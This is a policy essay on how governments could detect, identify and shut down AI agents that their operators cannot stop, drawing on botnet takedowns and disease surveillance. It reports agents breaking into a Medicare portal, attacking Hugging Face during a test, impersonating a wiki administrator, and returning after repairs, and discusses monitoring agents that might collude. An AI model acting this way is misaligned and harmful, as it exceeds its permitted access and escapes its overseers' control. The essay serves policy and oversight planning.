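A RAND exercise gives a better idea of what such a plan would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide. Participants wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an agent. They also noted that the government could see little of what the agents were doing and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

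The participants' pessimism about stopping the agents is weak evidence, since agents were already all over the world in the scenario. Their difficulty identifying the source of an attack is more informative. A military response to an attack wrongly blamed on China could be disastrous if the real source was a test at an American company, and that company might be the only party able to say so.

An earlier proposal would get closer to that evidence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how the US government could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Its three scenarios are loss of control, the theft of a model and the creation of a biological weapon. It proposes placing auditors inside AI companies and creating emergency response units. The auditors would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. In the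 spring of 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have seen the same alerts as the staff, but might not have judged them better.

All of these plans need a trigger, the point at which the body has to act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale of events and a governance framework that officials can start using before a crisis. Gruetzemacher calls the plan thorough and more specific than earlier work, and adds three classes of containment matched to an incident's severity. The playbook's scale is useful for deciding how drastic a response should be, but it would be too slow as a trigger for any response, because the 2026 incidents all seem to fall into its lowest category.

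In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed a five-level warning scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, outside testing. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment by a system and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

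The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It came from a test, so it might not count as a production incident, but it did measurable harm to another company, which is a mark of level 4. Officials could defend either reading, so someone must have the authority to choose one. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on an online forum, also raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who then speaks to the public.

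### Identifying agents, and using agents to watch them

A response body that receives a report still has to find out whose agent it is dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical systems outside the agent that would help. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when the law requires, as internet providers do with customer records in criminal investigations.

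An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent. If that copy creates others to share the work, their IDs can link them back to it. Existing identifiers do this badly because a login token works for only one service, and an internet address changes over time and may belong to several users at once. In the invented case of the forty rented servers, an ID attached to the agent itself would have led straight to the developer.

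But an agent that is ignoring its limits may also drop its ID or borrow another. In one incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that the agents made an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's, with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. Chan and colleagues note that IDs need cryptographic protection against forgery. Such protection would not stop an agent from posing as a human, who would have no ID.

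Their answer is partly for banks and websites to offer an agent channel, a connection meant only for agents, and require an ID to use it. If harmful instructions began spreading from agent to agent, a bank could close this channel without cutting off its human customers. Containing agents this way is attractive because it does so little collateral damage, but it works only if most agents use the channel, and websites struggle to keep them out of the human one. Chan and colleagues say that tests meant to tell people from software are unreliable. They also warn that the chance to steer agents into separate channels may pass as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

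Chan and colleagues want both people and agents to be able to report incidents. Reports would be most helpful for agents that run on someone's own computer, where no company can monitor them. The reports would need filtering, since an attacker could flood the system with plausible false ones. When they wrote, no reporting system committed a government or the industry to respond. A rollback system would reverse what an agent had done, as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, though it could not undo a physical injury.

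Having agents police one another is a small step from having them report on one another. Campedelli (2025) raises this idea in *A Criminology of Machines*, where he asks how policing might change once agents deal mainly with other agents. He distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from unlawful and criminal behaviour. For example, two agents that jointly distort prices in an online market may be deviant without breaking any law. He thinks deviance can be an early warning. Police officers generally have no power to act on it, but software that monitors a market could at least detect it.

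The best argument for using agents to police other agents is speed, because no human can follow thousands of them at once. But the July attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together, is a strong reason for caution. A monitoring agent built on the same model as the agents it watches might join in, or accept the same bad reasons for thinking that a target was not real. A different, simpler model would reduce that risk but might miss more. Since an agent has no legal standing, a person or public authority would still have to authorise anything beyond an alert.

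### Who would switch the agent off

Most of these proposals are vague about shutting down an agent that its developer cannot stop. A participant in an online forum on AI safety asked which agency is responsible for shutting down a rogue AI. The best guess was a cybercrime unit in the US Department of Defense. The UK's AI Security Institute seemed better informed but poorly equipped to pursue an agent across borders. The participant added that a serious candidate for the job should practice shutting down a simulated rogue AI.

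The drills are the most useful part of this suggestion, since they would quickly show whether a unit knew which cloud companies to phone and what authority to cite. Another participant pointed out that a rogue AI might support itself legally, for example by doing freelance work or selling software. A cybercrime unit would then have no reason to notice it.

Roberts makes a more aggressive proposal in the Australian defence press. *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?* takes the name from a novel in which an international force stops AI systems from becoming too powerful. His suggestions include economic sanctions, operations by the Australian Signals Directorate, and covert teams that attack hostile data centres and their power supply. These measures are meant for AI controlled by an enemy. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to an American company that was willing to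 cooperate, though slow to do so, and a covert team would not have helped.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares who would act under each proposal, on what information and with what powers. The last column shows the role of police, defence and public health.

| Proposal | Lead | Information | Trigger | Powers | Main gap | Police, defence and public health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
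| Ortega | A US agency, not named | Developers, within 24 hours | An event that weakens a claim in the security case | Coordinate containment, inspect models, order changes | Models in internal use | Police get attackers' details; health measures only for a biological attack; no defence role |
| Somani and colleagues | Shared by developers and governments | Developers, whistleblowers, data on computing resources | Still to be agreed | Developers contain; governments may require reports | Nobody can give orders | No separate roles |
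| Wasil and colleagues | US federal government | Auditors inside companies | An urgent threat to national security | Emergency response units | Agents run from abroad | Borrows methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning |
| Stix and colleagues | None singled out | Not tied to one source | Amount of harm and difficulty of stopping it | None; it is a planning tool | Too high a bar for the 2026 cases | Not divided by sector |
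| Chan and colleagues | None; service providers act | Agent IDs, reports from people and agents | A report or suspicious traffic | Close agent channels, reverse actions | Agents without an ID | No defence or health role; investigators may obtain identities |
| Campedelli | Police, perhaps using agents | Agents watching other agents | Deviant, unlawful or criminal behaviour | Unsettled | Watchers may fail in the same way | Policing only |
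| Forum suggestion | A military cybercrime unit | Not specified | A rogue AI at large | Shut it down, by force if necessary | Legal authority | Policing and defence; no health role |
| Roberts | Defence and intelligence agencies | Not specified | A hostile AI | Sanctions, cyber operations, sabotage | Agents run by friendly companies | Defence; police in name only |

None of these proposals defines what the police, the armed forces and public health agencies would each do. Public health has the smallest role. Ortega includes vaccines and social distancing, but only to treat the consequences of a biological attack, and Wasil and colleagues use pandemic planning as a source of methods. The proposals hardly mention pooling weak reports, which is routine work for a health agency, although slow discovery caused most of the delay in 2026.

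China has come somewhat closer, at least on paper. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Listing them together should make it easier to use the same emergency system for all of them, but it does not by itself determine what a health official or a soldier would do about an agent.

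### A new agency, an existing one or a task force

A government could create a new agency to monitor and contain AI agents. The agency would have a clear remit and no older duties to distract it, and its powers could be written for the purpose. It would also need legislation and specialist staff, who would have little to do between incidents unless they also carried out inspections.

Public Knowledge, a US public interest group, had already proposed a federal AI authority in 2018, according to Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines*. The authority would have lent expertise to existing regulators, looked for gaps in the law and coordinated policy with other countries, but it would not have had sweeping power to make rules. Congress would have had to create it, although the president could have set up parts of it by executive order. Emergency response was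 not among its five tasks, so even if it had existed in 2026, another body would have had to deal with the agents.

Giving the lead to an existing agency would be faster. In the United States, one candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. IFP's main concern is AI systems that automate AI research, but CAISI's experts could also help verify whether an agent was behind an attack. Few people in government have this expertise. Participants in the RAND exercise pointed out that most experts work for private companies, so any lead agency might have to borrow them from the firms it was investigating.

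CAISI could advise a company to shut down a model but could not order it to. Police, cyber-defence agencies and military units each have their own limits, so any of them would lead well in some cases and badly in others.

The third form is a standing task force, in which staff from several agencies work together permanently while each agency keeps its own legal powers. It would require less new law than creating a new agency would. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that because severe AI scenarios are so uncertain, government should aim for informed policymakers and a speedy response (CNAS, 2025). A small permanent team fits that advice better than a large institution designed around one scenario. Task forces usually struggle because each agency can assume that another is in charge, and because staff drift back to their old jobs when nothing happens for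 a year.

Australia's experience in September suggests that having no one clearly in charge did more damage than lacking a dedicated body. The country already had a cyber-defence agency and an AI Safety Institute, but neither heard about the Medicare break-in for days because nobody had a clear duty to tell them. A new taskforce is reviewing how the government handles such cases, but the review does not provide a team on call to respond to them.

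By contrast, the president could set up the US Super Intelligence Force quickly, but without legal powers it may find it hard to punish companies that ignore its demand that they notify victims.

For incidents like those of 2026, the most sensible arrangement is probably a standing task force inside an existing agency, with one official who can call on other agencies' powers. Investigation is the best candidate for a separate body because investigators may have to criticise the people who ran the response. Aviation separates it for the same reason. These are judgements about organisation, and there is little direct evidence for them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), which surveyed 24 US experts for RAND, describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms as uncertain. No government has yet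 tried any of the three forms on an agent that its operator could not stop.

### Whether existing duties are enough

Techdirt calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. One could go further than Techdirt and argue that no new body is needed, because an agent is software that a company chose to run, and a special force for rogue machines would imply that the machines were to blame. On this view, the incidents of 2026 were ordinary failures of care, and the remedy is to make developers monitor their systems, report what goes wrong and pay for the damage.

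There are good reasons for this. In every well-documented case of 2026, the operator was able to stop its own agents. A public rescue service could also make developers careless. Chan and colleagues raise this concern about rollbacks, since a developer has less reason to prevent its agent's mistakes if someone else will undo them. A response body should therefore be able to bill the developer.

But a developer responsible for an agent may still fail to stop it in time. Even if the owner of a burning building is liable for the fire, the neighbours will want a fire brigade. OpenAI was slow to shut down the models behind the July attack and to tell Australia about Medicare. According to Techdirt, it also seems to have known about the agents on the German wiki for months before the case became public. A court could eventually award damages for such delays, but victims cannot sue or change their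 passwords if they do not know about the intrusion.

Ordinary law also depends on knowing whom to hold responsible, but outsiders who see an attack may only be able to guess. If an agent uses a freely downloadable model on a private computer, there may be no developer watching it and no obvious company to contact. Even a known developer may be in a country whose courts and police have no reason to act quickly.

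The evidence for these needs is uneven. Events so far justify having a place to report incidents, someone required to pass on warnings, and the power to demand records. The argument for a public body that can shut down an agent without the operator's help rests on events that have not happened yet, in which the operator is unknown, unwilling or unable to act. Police and technology companies have stopped harmful software under those conditions in operations against botnets.

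## Lessons from police and industry action against worms and botnets

Malicious software is the closest practical comparison for an agent that its operator cannot or will not stop. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. A botnet is a network of computers infected with software that lets someone else control them. Both spread across borders, usually without the computers' owners knowing, and responders have to act while the author hides or fights back. Responders have often contained these programs, but for a long time they had little success removing them.

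### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

The Morris worm, named after the student who wrote it, began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, most of them used for research. The worm got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using shortcuts that let users move between neighbouring computers without logging in again. By early the next morning it had reached thousands of machines. It deleted nothing, but it copied itself so often that computers slowed down and ran short of storage.

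GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a confused response. People who noticed the worm did not know whom to tell, so they telephoned and faxed one another. Many sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but made it harder to learn about repairs. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory received conflicting advice and had no specialist who could judge it. University programmers did most of the analysis of the worm. By the evening of 4 November most sites were clean, but some had still not reconnected almost a month later.

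Nobody had the job of counting the infected machines. The press figure of 6,000 reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked other users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000.

In mid-November DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It had five staff, and more than 100 specialists agreed to be on call. The team coordinated responses to emergencies and passed on information about flaws and repairs. It had no authority and could only make recommendations. GAO called for a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the whole internet.

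Even so, a small team that everyone knows how to reach is useful. It would probably have passed on OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in much sooner than happened through the public inbox. CERT could start within about two weeks of the worm partly because it did not give orders. For the same reason, a team like it could do little about a developer that refused to cooperate.

### The Conficker Working Group

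The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many computer owners had not installed the patch. Each infected computer then looked for instructions from the worm's author, who could have used millions of these computers to steal data or overload other networks.

Older botnets looked for instructions at a few dozen fixed addresses, and defenders had learned to block those. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names (addresses such as example.com) every day and tried them all. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to send out a new program. But every copy of the worm calculated the same list, so researchers who had analyzed its code could work out future lists and register the names first.

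The security company FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. It kept the botnet's owners out for about two weeks. Then it ran short of money for the domain names, and the owners regained control of the machines.

Conficker's opponents avoided the cost by going to the registries, which run domain endings such as .com. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Microsoft, three large registry companies, university researchers and an FBI representative were among those who met in Atlanta on 3–4 February 2009. On 12 February, 83 days after the worm appeared, Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group. By then the group held every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days. It pointed the names at "sinkholes", servers that give infected machines no instructions but record where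 they are. Georgia Tech, a university, stored the data because competing companies accepted it as neutral.

Conficker's author adapted quickly, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the group's members. Four days after the announcement, a new version appeared that could receive updates without a domain name. By early March, researchers had found another version, which from 1 April would draw on 50,000 domain names a day under 116 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries.

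The group now had to block 50,000 names a day instead of 250. ICANN had about three weeks to contact more than 100 national registries, which it had never tried to do in an emergency. The Chinese authorities had already agreed to help with the earlier versions, more readily than the group expected. Some registries wanted a court order before they would act on a name that somebody already owned, and a few said their national law did not allow the scheme. One accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every name. ICANN (2010) describes a containment period of nearly a year, longer than most members of the group had expected.

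To stop updates by blocking domain names, the group had to block almost every one. Under the earlier versions, each infected computer tried all 250 names, so a single missed name could reach every infected computer that was online that day. The group missed two or three names in March (the review gives both numbers), and in all nearly a million computers moved to the new version. That version tried only 500 of its 50,000 names. If each computer chose them at random, one missed name would reach about 500 ÷ 50,000 = 1% of computers in a day. But these computers could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching 1% might be enough to spread an update widely. In April the worm's author used the direct connections to install spam software and a fake antivirus program, which the group's control of the domain names did not prevent.

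Almost all the members interviewed thought they had prevented a major attack, but they were judging their own work, and The Rendon Group concedes that the worm's author does not seem to have tried very hard. The failure to remove the worm is much clearer. A year after it appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried one of the early versions, and one member called this side of the effort an "absolute failure".

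The worm persisted for several reasons. Many owners never updated Windows, often because they had pirated copies. Infected USB sticks put the worm back on machines that people had just cleaned, including computers attached to hospital equipment. The sinkholes showed where the infected machines were, but the worm's author had used encryption to prevent anyone from taking control of them just by registering a domain name. A leading member of the group also complained that laws against running software on a computer without its owner's permission stopped researchers and governments from releasing a cure.

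Volunteers did most of the work, many of them on nights and weekends, and they burned out. By late March at least 300 people were on the group's mailing list, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The US government did so little that one member described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". US-CERT, the federal government's emergency team, joined the list only in mid-March, although researchers had recognised the threat by January.

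The members disagreed about what the government should have done. Several wanted it to support such groups but not lead them, since leadership by Washington would have made international cooperation harder. Everyone who discussed the police wanted them to do more, because industry could contain a botnet but could not arrest anyone. None recommended a permanent organisation for every threat, because each threat is different. That is a fair objection to a standing task force for agents, but the group itself relied on permanent bodies such as ICANN and the registries, and on people who had worked together before. Its members most wanted a shared system for collaborating, with no more than five paid staff to do the daily work.

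### Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later rented out access to the computers it infected. When a victim opened an infected Word document, Emotet installed itself, and customers could then add their own software, such as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In 2017 Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for weeks, and the damage and repairs cost $1.4 million.

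In January 2021, police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over the Emotet botnet. Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, which helps prosecutors in different countries work together, coordinated this takedown, an operation to disable malicious software or the servers that direct it. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Emotet used several hundred servers around the world. The police switched these off and also redirected the infected machines to servers of their own. This avoided the problem FireEye had with Srizbi, where the criminals could reconnect to machines that nobody had cleaned.

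Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) uses an FBI affidavit to explain the central step in the Emotet takedown. Foreign police got into an overseas server that distributed Emotet's updates. They wrote their own file and, with the FBI, delivered it to infected computers, where it cut the connection to the criminals.

The affidavit reports 1.6 million infected computers between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, of which 45,000, or just under 3%, were in the United States. Even if US authorities had cleaned every infected machine in the country, they would barely have reduced the botnet. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds Sweden to the countries that helped.

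The January file stopped Emotet from installing anything more. As ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* points out, it did not remove the malware Emotet had already installed, so victims still had to learn that they had been infected. Investigators sent information about them to the worldwide network of emergency response teams that had grown from the five people at Carnegie Mellon. Dutch police also set up a website where people could check whether Emotet had stolen their email address.

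The January file also contained a routine, timed for 25 April, to remove Emotet itself. The routine ran on about one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. The Conficker group never came close to neutralising infections on this scale. The operation was still incomplete, because Ukrainian police had arrested only two people. Emotet returned in November 2021, when the operators of another botnet began installing a rebuilt version.

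In August 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners took over the Qakbot botnet and removed its malware from infected computers in a single operation. Ransomware gangs also used Qakbot to get into computers. The FBI gained access to Qakbot's servers and identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Largest U.S.-Led Operation Takes Down Qakbot Botnet and Malware*. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which instructed each machine to download an uninstaller. The FBI had a court warrant to do this on private computers without first asking the owners.

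The Justice Department also announced the seizure of more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Victims had paid about $58 million in ransoms linked to Qakbot between October 2021 and April 2023, and its administrators took a share. The agencies that ran the operation supplied these figures. Their count of infected computers covers those they identified, not those they cleaned. Like Emotet's, the uninstaller was designed to prevent further infections through the botnet.

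### Points of control

All three botnets had points through which their authors sent instructions. Emotet's few hundred servers controlled 1.6 million computers, so police had to take over only a tiny fraction of the machines. The Morris worm ran without instructions from anyone, and people had to repair each computer separately. The worm was still easier to remove than Conficker, mainly because the internet was small and most infected machines had a systems manager nearby.

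An agent could resemble either. If it calls a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer has a better point of control than police have had over any botnet. Cancelling one access key could stop every copy at once, as in the invented case of the forty rented servers. If the agent has instead copied the model, responders would have to find each machine that runs it.

Hardware makes agents that run on the largest AI models easier to find than Conficker, which ran on ordinary home computers and used so little of their capacity that owners rarely noticed. These models need specialised chips, which relatively few companies rent out, and a model in constant use runs up a bill. Responders could start with those companies instead of searching millions of homes. This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve, and it applies only to the model, because the harness can run on almost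 any computer.

Cloud companies would therefore play roughly the part that registries played against Conficker. That precedent is encouraging, because most registries acted within weeks, mostly without payment or a court order, once someone showed them the evidence and told them exactly what to block. But some national registries later said they would stop, citing the cost or legal concerns. Cloud companies would also have more to lose, because they would be cutting off customers, whereas the registries were usually blocking names that nobody used.

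The Conficker group had a small version of this problem. The worm's lists sometimes included the address of a real business, and one address due to come up on 13 March 2009 belonged to Southwest Airlines. Requests from millions of infected computers might have brought down the airline's website, so the company redirected that address to a sinkhole. The group also shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and quickly restored them. Such overlap with legitimate use would be normal with agents. An agent that has stolen a company's login is using a real account, and closing it could also stop the company's work. A response body would need a way to reverse a mistaken shutdown within hours, and someone on call with the authority to do it.

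### Contacts, clues and preparation

Responders to malicious software share technical indicators that let others recognise the same attack, such as file fingerprints (short codes calculated from a file's contents) and the addresses of control servers. The research institute SRI published an analysis of the new Conficker version by 8 March 2009, more than three weeks before that version was due to start using its new lists. Several members said a six-month analysis would have come far too late.

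File fingerprints would be less useful against agents. Even Emotet changed its code each time it ran, though investigators could still look for its servers. A copied model file has a fingerprint, but a tiny alteration to the file would change it. Better clues include access keys, account names, server addresses and things agents leave in public, like the accounts and instructions that later agents picked up in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The developer will usually have most of this information, so sharing has to begin with the developer, whereas antivirus companies could study Conficker without its author's help.

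Sharing information can also help attackers. In 1988, when programmers at Berkeley circulated repairs to everyone, they also showed intruders where the flaws were. The Conficker group asked researchers to remove part of a paper about the worm. An agent with internet access might be able to read such publications, so responders would probably have to send the most useful details only to the companies that need them.

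Most of the Conficker group's central members already knew and trusted one another, so they could start sharing information privately without contracts or long checks. Relying on personal contacts also kept useful people out. One researcher who joined more than a month late said that nobody had invited his team. A list of official contacts still works when people change jobs. ICANN saw the need for one while trying to reach the national registries, and afterwards began to identify a security contact at each. A response body could do the same with developers and cloud companies before an incident, at very little cost.

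The long preparation behind police action against botnets is harder to copy for AI agents. Police took over Emotet after a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a response body could have used only the contacts, draft legal requests and technical tools it already had. The Emotet operation is therefore a good guide to how much police would need to have ready, but not to how quickly they could respond to an agent.

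### Agents that change what they do

Conficker's author adapted the worm by writing and releasing new versions, each of which took days or weeks. In between, the copies already on people's computers could only follow their existing code, so defenders could calculate which domain names they would try the next day. The Emotet and Qakbot removals also relied on this predictability, since infected machines would run a police file that arrived through the usual channel.

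Responders cannot count on this with an agent, since its behaviour can vary from one run to the next, so they cannot calculate a list of its next moves. Campedelli also warns that agents can learn from one another and coordinate in ways that nobody programmed. A message telling an agent to stop might work if it had merely misunderstood its task, but depending on that would be reckless.

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its software and restarted its tests, and a day later its agents were back on the internet. This suggests that closing one route is not enough when an agent can look for others, though it does not prove that the agents were resisting the repair. An agent that was resisting could do in minutes what took Conficker's author weeks, and it might learn of the responders' plan if they discussed it on a system it could read.

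This makes simultaneous action even more important than it was against Emotet. If responders cancel an agent's access key on Monday and close its cloud accounts on Wednesday, the agent may have new keys and accounts by Tuesday. Responders should find as many of its means of access as they can, then close them all together. However, the agent can do more damage while they search. If it is already harming people, it would usually be better to cut off the model immediately and accept that some traces will be harder to find.

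An agent with a valid login can work with ordinary programming tools and may leave no malicious file. The Morris worm also posed as a real user after guessing a password, but it left its own code on the machine. The agent's harness could also look like those that thousands of companies run. Antivirus scans and uninstallers, the main means of removing malware, would then be of little use. Investigators would have to rely on what the account did and on the developer's record of what the model wrote.

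The files an agent leaves behind could be easier to deal with than a worm. Conficker remained on millions of computers after its author had apparently lost interest, and any of them could still infect others. Once a developer cuts off access to its model, an agent's remaining files are harmless until someone connects them to another model. Any passwords the agent stole, however, stay dangerous until their owners change them. A copied model is more worrying because anyone who finds it could start it again.

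A response body would also compete with the rest of computer security for people. When The Rendon Group's interviewer asked whether defenders could have handled two threats like Conficker at once, one member was confident they could and another thought they had no chance. A third said they had already faced two at once, and that Zeus, a botnet making large profits for criminals, had grown so big partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

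The Conficker group could see which networks the infected computers were on, but it also lacked people to contact all the owners and make sure they cleaned their machines. Public health services have long done similar work with patients and their contacts.

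## Lessons from disease surveillance and quarantine

A disease outbreak usually starts as a few puzzling cases in different places. A doctor sees a patient with an odd fever, and a laboratory in the next town gets a sample it can't identify. Most countries require both by law to report certain diseases to a health agency, often within a day, and the agency looks for a pattern that neither could have seen alone. A company that notices a stray agent is in much the same position as that doctor. The large developers already do some of a health agency's work within their own companies, but very little of it across companies.

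### From patients to agents

Disease reporting works because health agencies publish a list of notifiable diseases, with case definitions that say which symptoms and test results count. The closest US equivalent for AI agents is the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, which asks organisations to send information about control incidents and near-misses to one centre at NIST and another at the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance's definition of a control incident is a start, but counts still vary widely. TechRadar reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, while the article itself puts the number at more than 80.

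Doctors can report only the cases they notice, so health agencies also look for disease themselves. Some keep chickens outdoors and test their blood for viruses that mosquitoes carry. The federal guidance suggests a similar method using "canaries", which are decoys such as a fake password placed where no agent should be, so that any use of one raises an alarm. Decoys could speed up discovery. Google took roughly four months to confirm the May break-in by its model, according to TechRadar.

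Laboratories then confirm which patients have the disease. Early Ebola looks much like malaria, so officials sort cases into suspected and confirmed, and start work on the suspected ones. With a suspected category for AI incidents, Services Australia could have reported the Medicare break-in on the first morning, before it had confirmed the flaw. Victims also have no public laboratory that can examine their logs and determine whether an agent was responsible. The researchers who rebuilt AISI's test to study Mythos 5 did something similar, but only as a one-off.

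When the cause of an outbreak is unclear, field investigators travel to the site, interview patients and work out who fell ill and when. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has trained people for this since 1951. The equivalent for AI agents would be a public team with the right to enter a developer's offices, question staff and read the records. The outside researchers who visited OpenAI after the July attack did similar work, but they needed the company's permission.

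Contact tracers ask each patient whom they have met, then check on those people until the danger has passed, which takes 21 days for Ebola. Tracing an agent means listing every account, server and other agent it reached. Computer logs should be more reliable than a sick person's memory. But investigators lose track of the agent where one company's logs end. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop discussed how to trace activity across several agents, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST plans to work on common practices for this.

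Isolation separates people who are ill, while quarantine restricts people who may have caught the disease but seem well. Developers do both with agents. Anthropic effectively quarantined its models in July by stopping all its cyber evaluations. Under the federal guidance, operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails. Like quarantine, this is sensible because nobody can tell whether an unmonitored agent is misbehaving. No comparable routine covers agents from different companies on the same cloud service.

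Health agencies also warn the public and describe the symptoms to look for. Under the guidance, developers should publish details of an incident as early as feasible, where appropriate, but the decision is theirs.

### The International Health Regulations

Because diseases cross borders, governments have also agreed to report to one another. The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to the Pacific news service PINA. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it could seriously affect public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

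A similar test would have caught the Medicare break-in, because two of the answers would have been yes: the break-in was unusual and had crossed a border. The deadlines would have helped less, because they bind governments, not companies. A treaty on agents would need national laws that require developers to report to their own government first.

WHO can take reports from charities, newspapers and others without waiting for a government to come forward. It can then ask the government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. A response body should have the same right, because victims sometimes notice an agent before its developer does, as Hugging Face did.

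If an outbreak is serious enough, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of experts. WHO then recommends measures to countries but can't make them comply.

Countries agreed to amend the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024 (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*). The amendments became binding on 19 September 2025 in every country that had not rejected them by July, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. This process is much quicker than waiting for each country to ratify a text, as the separate Pandemic Agreement requires.

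Each country must now designate a national authority for the Regulations, and a new mechanism will coordinate funding for countries that lack laboratories or trained staff. WHO can also declare a "pandemic emergency", its new highest alert level. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the conditions for declaring one include a virus that threatens to spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems.

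The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, mainly because they wanted to keep control over their own health security, a reason the South Centre considers misguided. Such objections would matter even more in a treaty on agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so a treaty without the United States would leave out the government best placed to demand their records.

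### Ebola in 2014 and 2026

Guinea notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). By May 2015, more than 11,000 people had died.

WHO had plenty of warning in between. Experienced staff, some just back from the field, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières sent messages about how serious the outbreak was. In April WHO itself called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference. Ashish Jha, who co-chaired one of the independent reviews, says in LSHTM's *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms* that people at WHO knew by the spring that the outbreak was getting out of control.

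The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO's governing board requested, found many reasons for the delay. Some national authorities at first denied that they had cases. Organisations used conflicting case definitions and would not share their data. WHO's leaders were reluctant to challenge governments, and critics had attacked them for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza a few years earlier. They also had only two choices, a full international emergency or none. The panel asked for an intermediate level of alert that would bring in help sooner. The amendments instead added a level above the existing emergency, called a pandemic emergency.

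Countries also suffered for reporting outbreaks. More than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had advised, which hurt the affected countries' economies and made it harder for medical staff and supplies to reach them. Other governments could see that reporting an outbreak might bring them the same harm. AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's disclosures led to lawsuits and bad press, and a company can avoid having anything to disclose by never searching its old transcripts. The panel suggested insurance that would pay countries when an outbreak hurt their economies. A better incentive for developers might be a lower penalty for incidents they report promptly and a much higher one for incidents they conceal.

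The Ebola epidemic of 2026 suggests that an early emergency declaration by WHO may not be enough to contain an outbreak. WHO declared an emergency in May, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). Six months later there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). No approved vaccine existed for this species of the virus, and the outbreak began in a part of the country with poor security.

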